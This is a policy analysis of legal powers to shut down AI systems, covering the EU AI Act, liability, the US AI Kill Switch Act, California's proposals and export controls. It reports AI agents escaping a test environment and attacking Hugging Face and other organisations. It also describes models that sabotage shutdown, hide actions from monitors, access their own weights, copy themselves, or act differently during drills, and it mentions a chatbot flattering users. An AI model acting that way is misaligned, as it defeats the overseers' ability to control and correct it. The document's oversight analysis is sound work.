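Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if somebody dies and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the article covers only high-risk systems, it will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply.

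Its definition of a serious incident depends on harm, which includes death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and the infrastructure disruptions. A system that failed to respond to its operators' commands for an hour without causing any of these harms would fall outside the definition. So might a blackout that engineers reversed the same evening, unless it caused one of the other harms. Aviation investigators learn a great deal from near misses, but a regulator who receives reports only after people are hurt cannot use them to prevent the first injury.

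Article 73 will also not cover most machines that move. Cars never came under it, and machinery no longer does since the Digital Omnibus. If a warehouse robot injures someone, its maker may have to report the accident under other laws, but not under Article 73. Medical devices have their own reporting system, so their providers need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the article.

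Fines under the Act can be far larger than those Cruise paid. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking most duties for high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. The higher figure applies, except for small companies, where the lower one does. General Motors had revenue of about $172 billion in 2023, so a 1% limit would have allowed a fine of up to $1.7 billion for misleading regulators, roughly 800 times what Cruise paid. Authorities must still keep fines proportionate.

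The 3% fine applies to a list of duties that includes the deployer's duty to suspend a risky system. This is the closest these laws come to a fine for failing to terminate. The list does not mention Article 73, so authorities would have to punish a missing incident report through the provider's duty to maintain reporting procedures, or through national penalties.

### Who answers for the machine

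Suppose a delivery robot ignores a stop command and breaks a pedestrian's leg. One company wrote the driving software, another installed it in the robot, and a supermarket operated it. The developer blames the installer for routing the stop signal through the main computer. The installer blames the supermarket for skipping the weekly test. The supermarket says only the developer could have stopped the robot remotely, and all three may be partly right.

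California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers all three companies in the example but does not divide the blame among them, and each can still dispute that it caused the injury or argue that others were at fault. A company may also argue that nobody could have foreseen the robot's behaviour. In practice, that defence can come close to the forbidden one, because unforeseen behaviour is much of what people mean when they call an AI system autonomous. AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable, so the pedestrian still has to prove negligence or a defect.

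Criminal liability tends to fall on the person nearest the machine. Before the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, Uber had chosen the software and the route, and had decided to have a single person watch the road. Yet a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

A legislator can avoid this by naming the responsible institution in advance. The EU's parking regulation makes the manufacturer solely responsible for compliance, even if other companies operate the system, and requires the operating manual to name the people responsible for each task. This is clear, but it puts the duty on a company that may have no staff in the car park. Britain divides responsibility between the authorised company and the licensed operator, which more closely reflects who does what but may lead to disputes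 about which of them failed. Such disputes matter less for a termination duty if both companies must be able to stop the machine and each is liable for its own failure to do so.

Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the injured person and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to wait for fault to be decided.

### Whether liability is enough

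Some economists would question the need for a termination duty, because a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will stop its system whenever the expected harm exceeds the cost of stopping. The company knows its own machines better than any regulator does, and liability doesn't require anyone to define human control or set deadlines that may be wrong. Insurers would charge more for a fleet without a good off-switch. A court, with all the facts in front of it, can also judge what was reasonable.

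The Cruise figures show how weak this incentive can be. Cruise estimated that, without the recall, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars were covering roughly a million miles a month, so the chance of another such collision in the three weeks before the suspension was about 0.7% to 7%. With damages of $10 million, the expected cost of continuing was $70,000 to $700,000, which may well have been less than the cost of grounding the fleet. If these numbers were right and included every cost, the economists would conclude that Cruise had no reason to stop. But nobody had calculated them on 3 October, and a company that has just learned of a fault should not assume that it is rare.

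Liability works worst when the possible harm exceeds the company's worth. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that a firm has too little reason to be careful if it cannot pay for the damage it might do, or if it may escape being sued. Suppose an alarm indicates a one in 1,000 chance that a system will cause £20 billion of damage. The expected harm is £20 million, so a shutdown that costs £1 million is worthwhile. But a company worth only £200 million cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss from leaving the system on is £200,000, which is less than the cost of shutting it down.

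Compulsory insurance narrows the gap only if the required cover is large enough. California requires $5 million of cover from an automated vehicle maker, less than the reported settlement with a single pedestrian. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages instead. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add a sum for the larger risk the company took. This would give companies a reason to care about disasters they could never pay for. The proposal depends on a smaller accident happening first, and on a jury's ability to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not occur.

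A fine for failing to stop avoids part of the problem, because the company owes it even when no harm results and it can be small enough for the company to pay. In the example, the company saves a net £800,000 by ignoring the alarm. If the regulator detects one breach in four, a fine above £3.2 million makes stopping cheaper. With a reliable log, the regulator might detect nearly every breach, and a fine slightly above £800,000 would be enough.

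The duty would also simplify lawsuits. In California, a court generally presumes negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and so causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. A pedestrian hurt by a runaway robot would then need to show only that the company missed its deadline to stop, rather than what a reasonable company would have done.

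## Government powers to order an AI system shut down

Fines and lawsuits give a company reasons to stop a dangerous AI system, but the company still decides whether to do it. Some legislators want public officials to be able to make that decision by issuing a shutdown order, which is a binding instruction to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system.

A government order to shut down an AI system is different from a company's duty to terminate the system and from its duty to keep the ability to do so. A duty to terminate, such as the one in the 2018 guidelines, requires a company to stop its system when people lose control of it, even if no official has noticed. A duty to keep the shutdown capability requires only that the company be able to stop the system.

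A shutdown order, like a duty to terminate, achieves little if the company has no working off-switch. If the law requires an off-switch and allows the government to order a shutdown, but imposes no duty to terminate, a supermarket whose delivery robots ignore commands may keep them running until an order arrives.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the government order a shutdown, but it contains no duty to terminate. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, could order a company to shut down a model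 in certain emergencies.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, $100 million would pay for 20,000 AI chips running for about 104 days. If the price fell to $1, the same training run would cost $50 million and the bill would no longer cover the model, even though it would be just as capable. Homeland Security could correct this when it updates the definitions, which the bill would require within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

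The bill applies to a company only if it operates a covered system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Affiliated companies' revenue counts towards the total. The bill exempts anyone who uses or offers the system only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

Such a company would have to be able to stop inference (running the trained model to produce output), end users' access, suspend accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk, and shut the system down. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) also lists throttling, or slowing the system, among the required abilities, but the bill's text only obliges the department to consider requiring it. The optional measures also include disabling a single capability and moving dependent operations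 to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A hospital whose delivery carts rely on the model would probably care most about the bill's backup measure.

The department would have to issue the capability rule within 90 days but could take 180 days to publish its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. Companies might therefore build their off-switches before seeing the government's advice.

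### Incidents, orders and penalties

Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
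- a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the item on deaths and damage depends on someone being harmed. This improves on the AI Act's reporting rule, which requires harm.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitor, and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights (the numbers it learned in training).

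This definition depends on what the system is trying to do, not on whether people can still intervene. If a robot's radio link fails or its supervisor falls asleep, people have lost control under a test of their ability to intervene, but the bill does not apply because the robot is still pursuing its intended goal. Conversely, a chatbot that flatters its users because flattery earned high ratings in training arguably pursues an unintended goal, even though its developer can switch it off at any time. Inspectors would also find the definition hard to apply because they cannot observe a system's goal directly, as they can when they measure how quickly a stop button works.

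The department would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their consent. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It could require anything from the suspension of one account to a complete shutdown.

The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". Preserving the weights lets investigators study the model and the company restart it later, so an order would normally suspend the model rather than withdraw it permanently. The bill sets no deadline in minutes or hours for the shutdown itself.

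A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The department would have five days to answer, and if it did not, the request would count as refused. A company that used the full 48 hours might therefore have its system off for a week before it got an answer. It could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not rule out a stay from that court.

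After the company confirmed that it had complied, the department would have to verify this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The bill requires no comparable check before a shutdown is ordered. A company could claim for years to have a working off-switch, and officials might not learn that it didn't work until they ordered the company to use it.

The maximum fine is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its model takes in more than $20 million a day, so a full shutdown could cost it more than the maximum fine for refusing. But the department could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an injunction. Executives who defied an injunction would risk being held in contempt, which would probably worry them more than the fine.

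The bill exempts a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This could undermine the whole scheme because, read literally, it would excuse a company whose off-switch failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it in that time. Congress could keep the exemption for minor matters such as late paperwork and remove it for off-switch failures.

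### Two robot fleets under the bill

Suppose a warehouse company rents a covered model from a large provider and uses it to route fifty robots. The supervisor tells the model to keep robots out of aisle 7, but the model continues to send them there. Homeland Security might treat this as a loss-of-control scenario because the model is not following its operator's instructions. The department would first have to decide that a warehouse is a high-stakes setting, a term the bill does not define. If the model had misread the map, the provider could argue that the model was still pursuing its intended goal.

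Any order would go to the provider, and the least disruptive one would suspend the warehouse's account. The robots could still finish their current routes, so the pickers would depend on the building's scanners and stop buttons. The bill does not require the warehouse company to have any, because it does not cover a company that uses the model itself and does not earn $500 million by offering it to others.

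Suppose a start-up runs 2,000 delivery robots on pavements in ten cities. It trained the driving software for $4 million and earns $30 million a year. It then installs an update that makes every robot ignore stop commands. Homeland Security could not issue an order under the bill, however many people the robots injured, because neither the software nor the company meets the thresholds. The cities could revoke the start-up's permits, but that would not stop the robots, because the start-up could not stop them either.

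The result would be the same if the start-up had downloaded a model that another company trained for $200 million. The bill would cover the model but not the start-up, which would still earn too little. Even a large robotaxi company might fall outside the bill, since it sells rides rather than access to its model. A court would have to decide whether a ride counts as a hosted service. Whether a machine can run somebody over depends on its weight, speed and surroundings, so training cost is a poor indicator of that danger, though it may be a reasonable indicator of whether a model can help design a weapon or break into computers.

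### The exclusion for structured testing

A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is sensible because developers might stop running such tests if the results could lead to an emergency order. A developer that builds a fake shutdown button to see whether its model will disable it should not face an order when the model does so.

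The exclusion could also apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out after escaping from a test environment. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of structured testing because they were still working on their assigned test.

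Homeland Security would have a fairly good reply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's servers are not a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the OpenAI evaluation might qualify as that.

The revenue test creates a separate difficulty because the bill supports two readings of it. A company has to earn $500 million from "such technology". If the phrase refers to each model separately, no company would be covered for a model that it uses only internally, because an unreleased model earns nothing. If it refers to the company's AI systems as a whole, OpenAI would easily qualify.

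The bill's drafters probably did not have this attack in mind when they wrote the exclusion. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, but the copy on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The drafters could close the gap by excluding a test only while all its effects stay inside the test environment, and by applying the bill to unreleased models of any company that already meets the revenue threshold.

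### Where the bill stands

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where he will have more influence because House Democrats, who will then have a majority, elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November.

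In its forecast *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with bipartisan support, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. AP reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged it to police itself. He could veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

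### California's path from veto to proposal

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which did not become law. It would have required the developer of a very large model to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began. A full shutdown meant halting the training, the model itself and all modified versions under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown, but the state's Attorney General could have sued a developer that violated it.

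Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* quotes him as calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best approach to protecting the public. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to H.R. 9917, as the start-up with 2,000 delivery robots shows.

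In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents but does not require an off-switch. Developers must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

California Governor Gavin Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked outside organisations. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how to require a kill switch and how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The order bound only the agencies, because a governor cannot impose such duties on private companies without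 the legislature.

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* recommends requiring companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

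To order a shutdown, California officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The company would have to act first. The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

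| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's report |
|---|---|---|
| When officials may act | After a covered incident | If a catastrophe is imminent or there is a serious risk of losing human control, and the company has not contained the system |
| Choice of measure | Proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive one that removes the threat |
| During a challenge | A request to reconsider does not suspend the order | The order stays in force unless a court suspends it |
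| End of the order | Not specified | When the imminent danger has passed |
| Tests of the off-switch beforehand | None specified | Regular tests by independent bodies |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |

California's trigger could apply earlier but may be harder to prove. Under H.R. 9917, a log showing a model disabling its monitor would be enough. In California, the same log would be evidence that humans may lose control, but officials would still have to show that this risk was serious or that a catastrophe was imminent. The best evidence would usually be on the company's own computers. The shorter reporting deadline would help, but only with incidents the company had noticed.

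The least-restrictive-means rule works well in the warehouse example. If suspending one account would stop the model from directing robots into the aisle, the state could not shut the model down for every customer. But officials may not know in advance which measure will be enough, and they lose time if they try the mildest first and it fails. The rule should therefore let them choose a stronger measure when they have good reason to doubt that a milder one will work.

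The article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan describes the shutdown protocols in more detail. Companies would plan with their cloud providers how to halt training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent technical bodies would regularly test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

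Such drills would expose a missing password or a cloud provider that nobody can reach at night. They would provide much weaker evidence about rare failures. If a company held a drill every three months for five years and all twenty succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure would still be about 14%, even assuming the model never changed. A model might also behave differently if it could tell a drill from a real emergency.

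According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and the developer cannot stop them. A California official also cannot shut down a copy in another country. Publishing the weights is therefore more like launching a rocket without an abort system than putting a robotaxi on the road, so controls need to apply before publication.

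The recommendations have no legal force. The legislature could take up new bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law". In the meantime, the state has to rely on slower means such as lawsuits. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks in the week of the report, but a judgment may take years.

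### Export controls and data centres

The US government already has power over AI models under export-control law, which the Commerce Department used to issue an order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Congress designed this law to control which goods, software and technology leave the country or reach foreign nationals, for national security and foreign policy reasons. The department does not have to show that a model has caused an incident or that anyone has lost control of it.

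Export controls are poorly suited to shutting down a dangerous AI system. An order barring foreign customers from using a model would leave a warehouse in Germany without its planning software, while identical robots in Ohio kept running. Congress also exempted most decisions under the export control law from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court, so a company would have less protection than under H.R. 9917, which provides for review by an appeals court.

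In Britain, an amendment on data-centre shutdowns would apply to data centres rather than to AI models or their developers. A data centre has an address and a power supply, so officials can find it and check whether its servers are off without understanding the model. But a shutdown may also interrupt hundreds of unrelated services, and the developer may be able to move the model to another data centre before officials arrive.

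British ministers also have a general emergency power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. A minister could probably use them to close a data centre, but would first have to establish that existing law was insufficient and then draft the regulations while the emergency continued. A specific power would save that time, and Parliament could attach conditions in advance. The 2004 Act's time limits would be worth copying.

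### An off-switch that attackers could use

A mechanism that can shut down a model used by millions of people would be an attractive target for saboteurs. Under both American proposals, however, officials would send an order rather than operate a switch themselves, and the company's staff would carry it out with the kind of controls that any large computer service needs anyway.

A criminal could exploit the government's power to order a shutdown by impersonating an official, perhaps with a cloned voice, and persuading the night shift to shut the model down. The company can guard against this by requiring a digital signature and calling back on a number agreed beforehand. Five minutes of checks would make little difference during an intrusion that lasts for days, but would be far too slow for a moving robot. This is another reason to keep a robot's emergency stop separate from any government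 order.

H.R. 9917 would also lead companies to send Homeland Security non-public information about their systems. The bill exempts this information from freedom-of-information laws, but the exemption does not protect it from hackers. The department should collect no more than it needs to check that the off-switch works.

### Services that depend on the model

If hospitals, ambulance dispatchers and warehouses all use the same model, shutting it down could do more harm than the incident that prompted the order. H.R. 9917 requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the capability rule, but an emergency order has to be proportionate only to the incident, not to the damage the shutdown would cause.

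Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 deaths unless officials shut it down, and two patients die each day hospitals go without it. The shutdown prevents ten expected deaths, so it saves lives on balance only if it lasts less than five days. If a backup system reduced the patient deaths to one every five days, that limit would rise to fifty days.

The length of an order therefore matters as much as the decision to issue it. California's report recommends lifting an order when the imminent danger has passed, and H.R. 9917 should contain a similar rule. The example also shows that a shutdown power depends heavily on preparation by people who never receive an order, because neither a government nor a model's provider can give a hospital a working fallback on the day of the emergency.

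### Misuse by officials

Officials could also use a shutdown power to punish a company that had offended them or to cut off a service their opponents relied on. Egypt's government used a similar power during the protests of January 2011, when it ordered internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country was offline for about five days.

H.R. 9917 leaves room for abuse. Almost any surprising behaviour by a model could count as pursuit of an unintended goal, so an official who wanted a pretext would probably find one. After an incident, the department could order the suspension of accounts that it had itself identified as posing a risk, including a risk of breaking the provider's terms of service. One of those accounts might belong to a newspaper. The department would also decide the first appeal against its own order. It would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets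 no deadline.

The power can be limited and still be useful. American courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days. A shutdown order could similarly expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge reviewed the evidence and extended it. Officials could then act at once in an emergency but could not keep a company closed on their own authority. The judge would need technical advice from someone who worked for neither the company nor the department.

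The danger of misuse would remain even without a dedicated shutdown power. An administration that wants to stop a model may use export controls or another law written for a different purpose, and such a law may offer fewer safeguards than one written for shutdowns.

### Orders that come too late

The attack on Hugging Face had ended before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so even an immediate report would have come too late for an official to stop it. If H.R. 9917 had been in force and had covered the attack, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after concluding that its agents were responsible. California's proposed 48-hour limit would have moved the deadline to 22 July, still more than a week after the attack peaked.

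Orders are more useful when the danger continues after someone discovers it. In the Cruise case, driverless cars with the faulty software kept running in California for three weeks after employees knew about the dragging, until a regulator took them off the road. An order could also stop a model whose developer denied there was a problem or wanted to finish a profitable contract before shutting it down.

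H.R. 9917 could allow officials to act before anyone is hurt. It requires an incident to have occurred, but a model that has hidden an action from its monitor meets that condition. Officials would still need hours or days to establish the facts and consult other agencies, which is far too slow to prevent harm that occurs within seconds.

### When the minimum becomes the norm

A legal minimum can lower standards if companies treat it as all they need to do. OpenAI says its stop system halts a job within 35 seconds of a decision. A competitor could decide that two hours satisfies the phrase "as soon as practicable" in H.R. 9917 and avoid paying for a faster system. Smaller companies might take their exclusion from the law as a sign that lawmakers consider their products safe.

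American negligence law offers some protection, because a company that has complied with a statute or followed its industry's custom can usually still be negligent if a reasonable company would have done more. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owner of two tugboats liable because the boats had no working radios to receive storm warnings. Most tug owners did not provide radios either, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new safety devices.

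A federal minimum is more harmful if it also prevents states from setting stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill on advanced AI, would as introduced stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California could then lose the 48-hour reports, and perhaps the independent tests, that its shutdown power would depend on. Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two sponsors, published an outline on 19 November that would let states keep more protective laws. Lieu has said he would reject any bill that barred states from going beyond the federal standard.
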